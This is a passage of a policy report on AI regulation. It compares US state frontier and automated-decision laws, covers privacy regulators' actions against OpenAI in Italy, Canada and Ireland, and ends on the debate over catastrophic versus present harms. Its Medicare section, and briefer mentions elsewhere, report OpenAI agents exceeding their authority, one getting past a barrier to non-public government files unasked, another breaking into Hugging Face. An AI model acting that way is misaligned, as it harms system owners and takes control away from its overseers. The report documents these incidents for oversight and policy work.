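Illinois added independent audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and followed its own framework, so a developer could pass with a framework that accepts a good deal of risk. The largest fine for a first violation would equal 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that must write a framework.

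The incident rules also have a gap. An Illinois developer must report a model's escape from human control within 72 hours if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer would probably have to report such a break-in only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The federal task force asked for much broader reporting in October but attached no penalty.

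### The two tracks side by side

| Subject | Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management, yearly impact assessments | $20,000 per violation | Repealed in May 2026 before taking effect |
| Automated decisions | Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers and users of software that materially influences decisions | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | $20,000 per violation | Takes effect January 2027 |
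| Automated decisions | California privacy agency's rules (2025) | Larger businesses under the privacy law whose software replaces human decisions | Notice, explanation, opt-out or human appeal | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | Compliance due January 2027 |
| Catastrophic risk | California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | Vetoed September 2024 |
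| Catastrophic risk | California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
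| Catastrophic risk | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Frameworks and audits due from January 2028 |

### Why the laws fared differently

Few companies have reason to fight a frontier law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, although analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By contrast, Colorado's first act would have affected employers, banks, landlords, hospitals and insurers, many of which have their own lobbyists. Holland & Knight (2026) note that its replacement has special provisions for health-care bodies, insurers, lenders and schools that were absent or less developed in the 2024 act. However, SB 1047 failed even though it also covered only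 a handful of companies.

The cost and strictness of the duties explain more. SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and Colorado's 2024 act all required companies to prevent harm as well as describe their precautions. In each case the governor objected and legislators settled for duties closer to disclosure, so legislation on catastrophic risk and on automated decisions fared more alike than the number of surviving laws suggests. But a large frontier developer still has to assess catastrophic risk and follow its own plan for reducing it, while a Colorado employer no longer has to check for discrimination in advance.

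The developers' support also helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, including its audit requirements, according to the Daily Herald. Many developers had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring one demands little more of them than they had already promised, and it also binds competitors that might not otherwise publish one. But the trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted while considering the bill. xAI, which had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, sued over Colorado's duties on discrimination. This fits the prediction that companies would accept rules on future dangers more readily than rules on the products they already sell or use.

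Evidence of harm does not explain why the catastrophic-risk laws fared better than Colorado's act. Researchers and courts had documented discrimination by algorithms for years, while no AI model had caused anything like the catastrophes the new laws define. The Hugging Face break-in does not explain these laws either, because Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, five days before the break-in began.

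A dispute over what counts as discrimination added to the pressure on Colorado, and it divided Democrats among themselves as well as from Republicans. Trump had already turned federal agencies away from cases about unequal outcomes between groups, which Colorado's 2024 act covered. But Polis, a Democrat, had raised the same point about intent eight months before Trump took office. The act's replacement also passed with broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

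The best single explanation seems to be how much the duties would cost and who would pay. California's privacy rules are a partial exception, since they cover many ordinary businesses and still survived, but in a weaker form, and the agency that issued them already had the legal power to do so.

### What state committees worried about

Legislators' interest in frontier models did not come from the committees that states had set up to study AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found such committees in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published, mostly from 2023 to 2025. They recorded every risk each report mentioned and compared the results with a database of 65 academic and other documents that classify AI risks.

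| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Loss or exposure of private information | 44% | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

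The study's text gives 13 percent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16 percent. The table's figure is more plausible, because 3 of 18 reports would be 16.7 percent and no whole number of reports comes to 13 percent. The study counted a single mention as much as a whole chapter, and one researcher did the matching, discussing it with others as needed. The comparison literature was also written to list risks, so it was bound to mention more of them. None of this affects the zero in the table's last row.

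Migineishvili and colleagues criticised the committees for treating risks briefly and for hearing more from industry than from unions or community groups. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

The states that passed frontier laws do not fit the pattern well. The sample includes California and Illinois but not New York. The California and Illinois reports in it are general ones on generative AI from 2023 and 2024, and California based SB 53 on the later report by Newsom's experts. So frontier legislation had its own specialists and sponsors, and it advanced in a few states while most committees were still writing about bias and privacy. In Colorado, the law that most directly addressed discrimination did not survive, despite wide concern about the problem.

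### Federal attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered AI models as well as automated decision systems, so it threatened both kinds of law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump tried again on 11 December 2025, but had to act indirectly, through an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and officials to consider withholding some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also called for a federal law to replace the state laws.

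Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's. He argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. A draft leaked in November had also criticized SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophe, but the signed order does not mention that law. Frontier laws were still vulnerable, because Trump also objected to state laws that violate companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to disclose information, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements.

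The executive order did not stop New York Governor Kathy Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later. The order may have made Colorado's legislators more willing to compromise, but Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes to the state's first act since 2024, and a court blocked that act in a case that xAI had brought.

Illinois legislators prepared for a possible federal law. A developer may follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state act if the state's emergency management agency finds them equivalent. The federal rules must also require independent audits about as strict as the state's. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a promise of outside auditors, but it would not qualify because it is voluntary.

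## Data protection authorities and general-purpose AI

In 2023 data protection authorities could act on ChatGPT without waiting for an AI law, because OpenAI had trained it on text containing personal data and was collecting more from its users. They were regulating the same models that worried the signatories of that year's warnings about catastrophic AI risk, but for different reasons.

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

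On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. News reports about the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to its later decision in the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, eight days after the pause letter, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

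The order went well beyond the bug. The Garante gave four main grounds, all based on the GDPR:

- OpenAI had not told users, or the people whose data it had collected from the web, what it was doing with their data.
- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
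- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

The second ground was the most threatening to OpenAI. The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. OpenAI could not rely on its contract with users for data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and it had no practical way to ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent. That left "legitimate interests", which a company may rely on if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its reasons for using the data. If the Garante had rejected this basis too, OpenAI would have had no obvious lawful way to train a model like GPT-4 on data about Europeans.

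On 11 April the Garante set out conditions for lifting its order against OpenAI and let the company choose between consent and legitimate interests as its legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, asked users to confirm their age and let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training. It said it could not yet correct false information about a person but offered to delete it. ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April.

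The privacy regulator's four-week block interrupted OpenAI's business more than the pause letter did. But OpenAI could keep developing stronger models throughout, and it did not have to change what GPT-4 could do.

### A fine and its annulment

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, informed people poorly, lacked age checks and failed to notify the authority of the March 2023 breach, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had also failed to run an information campaign the Garante had demanded earlier. The Garante now ordered the company to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

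The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. It ruled only that the Garante had no jurisdiction, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country deals mainly with that country's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. It then set up an Irish company, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante issued its fine nearly nine months later. It argued that it still had authority over infringements that ended before the recognition, and it had sent the DPC its documents on those that were continuing.

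The judges rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common interpretations. Under that opinion, when a company sets up in the EU during a case, the case moves to the authority in its new home country. Other European authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The judges acknowledged, however, that the question was new and complex, and split the costs between the two sides.

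The Garante also fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025, so PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* is wrong to call the OpenAI penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed over the launch of a generative AI product. The OpenAI case was still the most important test of whether a developer may train a leading model on personal data from the web, but it ended without settling the question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questions the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, was fined for mass surveillance, but it considers the findings against OpenAI hard to contest. ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up those findings, so OpenAI may still have to answer for its conduct in 2023.

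### The authorities' joint position in 2023

On 21 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, the G7 countries' data protection authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI. They pointed out that privacy law already applied to it, even where governments were still writing AI laws. They wanted developers to have a legal basis for using personal data, especially children's, and to guard against attacks that extract such data from a model. They also wanted developers to keep the model's output about people accurate and free from discrimination, and reminded them of people's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

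The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of more than 130 authorities, adopted a resolution along the same lines on 20 October, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its members endorsed the usual data protection principles as the basis for governing generative AI, among them collecting no more data than necessary and designing systems with privacy in mind.

Neither text was binding, and both served mainly to establish that generative AI belonged with existing regulators. Meanwhile, British ministers and the summit's organisers were treating the most capable models as a new problem that needed a new institution. The privacy regulators had good legal grounds for their position, as Italy had just demonstrated, but it covered only the part of the problem that involves personal data.

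### Canada's three-year inquiry

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of British Columbia, Alberta and Québec began a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023, after a complaint that the company had used personal information without consent. They published their findings on 6 May 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, they examined how OpenAI had developed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The authorities claimed jurisdiction because OpenAI offers its services in Canada and collects data from Canadian users.

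The regulators accepted OpenAI's reasons for building ChatGPT, such as helping with everyday tasks and scientific research. They objected to the amount of data OpenAI had collected and to its lack of safeguards. The company had not screened out sites likely to contain sensitive information, including social media and sites for children. It had also relied on implied consent, reasoning that people who post something publicly accept its further use. The regulators rejected this because people who wrote on a forum years earlier could not have known that a company would train a language model on their posts.

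OpenAI had also failed to warn users properly that ChatGPT could give false answers, including about named people. GPT-3.5 cited no sources, and GPT-4 cited them inconsistently.

OpenAI then told the regulators about a tool that finds and masks identifying details of private individuals in its training data. The federal commissioner accepted that the tool significantly reduces the risk to privacy. He also considered how familiar the public had become with generative AI, and concluded that OpenAI may rely on implied consent in future. OpenAI promised to explain its sources in plainer language and made other improvements, such as web search, so users can check answers.

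OpenAI changed how it handles data as a result, which is more than the Garante's annulled fine achieved. But the change came slowly, and the findings appeared about a year after OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT. The federal commissioner also cannot fine companies or issue binding orders under Canada's private-sector privacy law, so he depends on promises like these unless he goes to court.

### Ireland's reviews before launch

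The DPC works much earlier in a product's life. Many large technology companies have their main EU office in Ireland, and they can discuss a new product with the DPC before launching it. In September 2026 the DPC reported on this work from 2021 to 2025. Its staff had dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry.

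| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| AI's share of all such reviews, 2021 | About 1 in 35 |
| AI's share of all such reviews, 2025 | About 1 in 4 |
| Generative AI products | 143, or 79% of the AI total |
| Generative AI products in 2023 and in 2025 | 25 and 82 |
| AI products launched without a delay caused by the DPC | 95% |
| AI launches delayed or cancelled after the DPC intervened | 9 |
| Launched AI products that received recommendations, 2024 and 2025 | 59% |

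A company usually takes part voluntarily, and the DPC neither binds it to the recommendations nor approves the product. But if a company ignores a serious concern, the DPC can use its formal powers, as it did in 2024 when it went to court over X's use of users' data to train the chatbot Grok. Transparency was the DPC's most common concern, appearing in 72 percent of its recommendations.

The nine delays and cancellations may mean that the DPC let nearly everything through, or that companies fixed problems in time because they knew its powers. The DPC delayed or stopped four launches in 2024 and three in 2025, while the number of generative AI reviews rose from 36 to 82. Companies may have learned what the DPC expects, but its staff may also have had less time for each product. The DPC asks for at least eight weeks' notice, but many companies contact it much closer to the launch. Distinguishing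 between these explanations would require data on how often companies followed the DPC's recommendations.

The arrangement resembles the British safety institute's voluntary pre-release testing, but the DPC has a stronger negotiating position because it can use legal powers if negotiation fails.

### Sixty-one authorities on AI images

In early 2026, Grok users produced millions of sexualised images, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. That February, 61 data protection and privacy authorities declared that making intimate images of real people without their consent can violate privacy law. Jahangir (2026), in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, reports that the authorities named no company. The number refers to authorities rather than countries, since the signatories included Queensland's regional body, as OIC Queensland records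 in *Data protection authorities issue joint statement on AI-generated imagery and privacy concerns* (2026).

The authorities promised to share information about their cases as far as their laws allow. Britain's authority was already investigating X and xAI, and Canada's had extended an inquiry into X and opened another into xAI. A year earlier, the drafters of the EU code of practice had made it optional to consider this kind of harm. Privacy regulators did not have to ask whether the harm was specific to the most capable models, because an image of an identifiable person is personal data even if a simple model produced it.

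They may still find it hard to enforce their decisions abroad. Several authorities acted against Clearview AI but struggled to collect the fines. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Jahangir that enforcement is "virtually impossible without the support of local authorities" where a company is based. The United States has no federal privacy regulator to give that support to a foreign authority pursuing xAI. X has an Irish office, so within the EU the DPC can lead the case. The one-stop shop, which led to the Garante losing its fine, can therefore also help enforcement, provided the lead authority acts.

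### One model, two sets of questions

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes much of what goes into and comes out of a language model, such as a blogger's old posts, a user's questions about her illness, or a false answer about a local politician. It does not include instructions for making a nerve agent. A model trained only on microbial proteins may involve no personal data, even though Biden set his lowest reporting threshold for models of this kind.

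The two kinds of supervision covered different aspects of GPT-4. Before its release, testers working with OpenAI checked whether it could copy itself, and the Canadian authorities later investigated the data behind it.

| Subject | What a data protection authority can ask about GPT-4 | What a safety institute can ask about GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whose data did OpenAI collect, and on what legal basis? | Did the model learn dangerous skills, for instance in biology? |
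| Answers | Does it make false statements about real people or reveal private details? | Does it give real help with a weapon or a cyberattack? |
| Safeguards | Can someone extract personal data from it? | Can a user get around its refusals? |
| Behaviour | Does it use people's data for purposes they were not told about? | Does it deceive testers or evade their control? |
| Individual rights | Can a person see, correct or delete data about herself? | No equivalent |
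| Access to information | The authority can demand it | The institute generally depends on the developer's cooperation |
| Response to a bad result | Orders, a ban on processing or a fine, depending on national law | Advice to the developer and the government |

The authority has stronger powers than the institute, but the institute works on the questions that matter for catastrophic risk. An authority could still address some of those risks indirectly. In December 2024, at the DPC's request, the EDPB issued an opinion on AI models. It accepted that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training, subject to a case-by-case assessment, and stated that an authority may, as a last resort, order a developer to delete a model that it trained unlawfully. An authority could use that power to remove a dangerous model from the market, but only if the developer had trained it unlawfully.

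The EDPB also concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model itself, although it still applies to what users type into it. OpenAI's masking tool should therefore be good for privacy and, if it works very well, would leave privacy regulators with less to regulate. But an anonymous model could be just as good at finding weaknesses in other people's computers as one that contains personal data.

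The GDPR requires companies to assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms" that arise from the processing of personal data. These risks can include physical harm, which could support an argument for giving the authorities a wider role. But it would take a very strained reading to cover a pathogen designed with a model's help just because the model's training data included personal blogs.

### Who should enforce the AI Act?

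The AI Act gave data protection authorities a chance to extend their work. Each EU country had until August 2025 to choose authorities to supervise high-risk systems. The act already required data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies to supervise certain uses by police, border officials and courts. In a statement of July 2024, the EDPB asked governments to consider having data protection authorities supervise most of the other listed high-risk uses, particularly those likely to affect people's rights over their data. It excluded uses for which the act names another supervisor, as it does for banks.

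The EDPB argued that its members had already worked on AI and fundamental rights for years and were independent of governments. It also wanted them to be the single point of contact for the public and for other authorities, since a system such as a hiring tool will usually fall under both the AI Act and data protection law. One objection was that much of the AI Act comes from product safety law, which few privacy officials know. Many authorities also had more complaints than they could handle, and some governments may have preferred a body with a duty to promote innovation.

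The Garante, which had taken ChatGPT offline, had asked to enforce the AI Act in Italy. In September 2025, parliament passed a law that gave supervision to the national cybersecurity agency and a second role to the agency for digital government. The Garante kept its powers under the GDPR but received no general role in enforcing the AI Act. Six months later, it also lost its case in Rome.

In its proposal, the EDPB mostly sought a role in supervising high-risk systems, the part of the AI Act closest to Article 22 of the GDPR. On general-purpose models, it asked only for proper cooperation between the AI Office and the EDPB's member authorities. It did not seek to supervise weapons risks or loss of control.

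### The GDPR changes proposed in November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the same package in which it proposed to delay the rules on high-risk systems. Several would affect AI directly:

- Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify her.
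- The GDPR would state expressly that a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object.
- Developers could keep small amounts of sensitive data that remained in a training set despite their efforts to avoid it, if removing them would take disproportionate effort.
- Article 22 would set out when a company may take a solely automated decision, and a company could rely on a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

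The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor answered in a joint opinion in February 2026. They supported some simplifications, including more time to report data breaches, but strongly urged legislators not to adopt the new definition of personal data. The Commission said the definition codified a recent judgment of the EU's highest court, but the authorities thought it went well beyond the judgment and would significantly narrow people's protection.

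They had good reason to give the definition priority, because narrowing it would shrink every power an authority has, while losing on consent or Article 22 would remove only one rule. If a developer bought medical notes without names and could not link them to patients, it could argue under the proposal that the GDPR does not apply to its use of the notes, even though the hospital could still make the link. But a clearer definition would also help companies that really cannot identify anyone and now do costly paperwork in case they might. In June 2026 ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome of the package's data protection changes as open.

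The Article 22 change would do less than Britain's new law, because the company would still have to fit one of the three exceptions, but it would make the contract exception easier to use. A lender could tell a borrower in OQ's position that it needed the automated decision for the loan contract, and she could no longer object that a clerk could have made the decision instead.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

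Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Most reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in California. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

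KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported that the portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the files "not particularly sensitive" and was more worried that the agent had got past a barrier without anyone asking it to.

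The news took a long time to reach the prime minister:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after a review of past training and test runs.
- In early September, Marles met Sam Altman in California. The government had still heard nothing officially.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
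- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The government made the breach public on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and promised to find out why Australia's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

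Laws on data breaches would not have made OpenAI report any sooner. They generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, here Services Australia, not on the company whose agent gained access. Australia's scheme also applies only to personal information, and only if serious harm is likely. The agent's behaviour was an example of a model evading control, but the one well-established system for reporting digital incidents did not cover it.

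OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled it. Five days later both companies appeared before a joint parliamentary committee on AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised. White quotes his explanation in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*: staff had seen "a technical situation" and so contacted technical people. Kwon said that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately and could intervene at once when an agent exceeds its authority.

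The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), its members wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety. They also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. Kwon had told the committee that OpenAI would support compulsory incident reports.

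The government also ordered a rapid review, which the prime minister's department carried out with other agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists these as the national cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. It does not list the privacy regulator. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them.

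Albanese announced that reporting would become compulsory, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* described the promise that way. The recommendation is only to "consider" compulsory reporting within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and sets no starting date. Legislation is due in 2027, according to Information Age.

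The Australian government also plans a new AI safety regulator that could test models and impose penalties. Officials will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm. According to UA.News, the offence would cover developers who did not take reasonable precautions. It would address a difficulty with hacking laws, which usually require that a person intended the access. Federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

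The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the country's privacy law, announced no action over the breach. Its *Media centre* lists ten items from 29 July to 4 November 2026, including an investigation into a smart-glasses app and new guidance on automated decisions, but none on the OpenAI agent. The OAIC may have made enquiries in private, but if the files really held no personal information, it had little to investigate, whatever it thought of the agent's conduct.

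Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, said of the wider debate that companies calling for more regulation may not know "the extent to which they are regulated already", and that they had largely ignored how existing frameworks, especially on cybersecurity, apply to them. Her criticism is fair where a developer trains on Australians' data or has to keep such data secure. It applies less to cases where an agent enters a government website and finds only statistics.

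Her office had other work that autumn. It was receiving 60 percent more complaints than a year earlier. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the privacy law must also explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help make, significant decisions about people.

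## Do warnings of catastrophe displace present harms?

Australia planned its new AI safety regulator while its privacy regulator was struggling with a sharp rise in complaints. Privacy and civil rights advocates had warned since 2023 that attention to catastrophic risk would draw attention and resources away from present harms (the displacement objection). The Australian case does not prove them right, because complaints can rise for many reasons and a new regulator need not take money from an old one. Testing the objection requires knowing what officials would have done if nobody had warned of catastrophe.

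Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* in 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), experts said that stories about superintelligence were important but could distract from pressing issues. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this does not mean they describe the greatest risk.

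### What the advocates argue

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, responded to Geoffrey Hinton within days of his departure from Google in May 2023. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she argued that large models depend on surveillance data and on computing infrastructure that a handful of corporations control, and that those corporations decide what the technology does and whom it serves. She thought Hinton's hypothetical scenarios distracted people from this and saw no evidence that the models had a spark of consciousness. The argument about loss of control depends only on a capable system having the wrong goal, not on consciousness, but her point about corporate control holds either way.

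A month later she told the news site Context that predictions of doom overshadowed harms researchers had been documenting for years. She wanted privacy rules that limit how much data companies can collect, and she supported workers who organise against harmful uses of AI. Limits on data collection would also leave developers with less data to train more powerful models, so her remedy for present harms could slow the development of the systems that worried Hinton.

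Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and helped document racial bias in facial recognition software, argued in October 2023 that people who rank hypothetical existential harms above existing ones divert money and legislators' attention. Amba Kak, in AI Now's *AI isn't omnipotent, it's janky*, said that talk of futuristic risks distracts from what really scares the companies, which is "regulation today". Context reported that EPIC, the American privacy organisation, had listed harms that regulators could already act on, including the abuse of Kenyan workers who label data, the environmental damage from computing power and the spread of AI-generated propaganda.

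These advocates make three independent claims: that attention is limited, that talk of catastrophe suits AI companies, and that such talk changes whose expertise counts.

### Limited attention

A legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, and an official who spends a month on biological weapons cannot spend that month on hiring software. Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in Noema magazine in 2023 that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a prominent subject attracts still more notice.

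Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks. They collected 167 papers by following references from a core set and searching databases. They sorted the harms into 14 categories and recorded whether each affected individuals, society or the living environment. Bias and discrimination appeared especially often. Yet they argued that officials at the Bletchley summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process had concentrated on narrow technical ideas of safety and on speculative catastrophes.

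Domínguez Hernández and colleagues showed that researchers had written a great deal about present harms, but they did not count what ministers discussed or compare it with earlier years. Many of the papers they reviewed had not been peer reviewed, and their database search ended in July 2023. Their Hiroshima example is also doubtful, because the AI Act's examples of systemic risk, which include bias and privacy violations, came from the G7's code of conduct.

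Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the objection into a formal argument so that they could check each step. In their version, critics hold that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy and call for self-regulation.
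- AI companies steer discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on future AI.

The critics' argument also requires that these effects distract from harms AI causes now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. They note that Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in California while vetoing SB 1047. They also argue that attention to future dangers does not always come at the expense of current harms, because a rule against a current harm may reduce a future danger too.

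They concede that there may be some distraction. In their example, a regulator worried about bias might have developers clean their training data, while one worried about loss of control might consider that useless. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, the second author, is on one side of the dispute through his work at the Future of Life Institute.

Their case about legislation is weaker now than when they made it. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had put few binding duties on companies over discrimination anyway, and Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk a year after his veto. But the critics' evidence has similar problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and argued that speculation about it was hindering the regulation of present harms. Their examples of its political influence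 include SB 1047, which failed, and technology investors' ties to JD Vance, who told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Their review is better evidence about the papers themselves, which seldom discussed infrastructure, corporate power or politics.

Some people who work on catastrophic risk accept that it will take up attention and argue that it deserves to. In June 2023 the editors of Nature called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. A reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), starts from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That principle is a good reason to put catastrophe on the agenda, but a minister cannot use it to decide how to divide a budget between a small chance of disaster and many certain, smaller injuries.

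### Whether the warnings suit AI companies

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues against dividing the debate into two camps. It also collects the benefits that critics think companies get from talk of existential risk. They say this talk makes companies' products look powerful and their executives the people regulators consult. Burdensome rules on advanced models can keep out competitors. A company can also call for regulation of a future system and avoid questions about copyright or surveillance in the products it already sells.

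Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives draw attention to future dangers, which makes current harms look small and their companies look indispensable. He contrasts them with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He doubts that the AI executives agreed on their approach in secret and thinks it more likely that they saw the story working and kept telling it.

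As evidence, he writes that an American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a September 2023 speech. He is right that official priorities changed. But the idea was not new to officials, since the White House had considered superintelligent AI in October 2016 and set it aside. And after von der Leyen's speech, the EU adopted binding duties on the most capable models, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant to protect the developers of those models from regulation.

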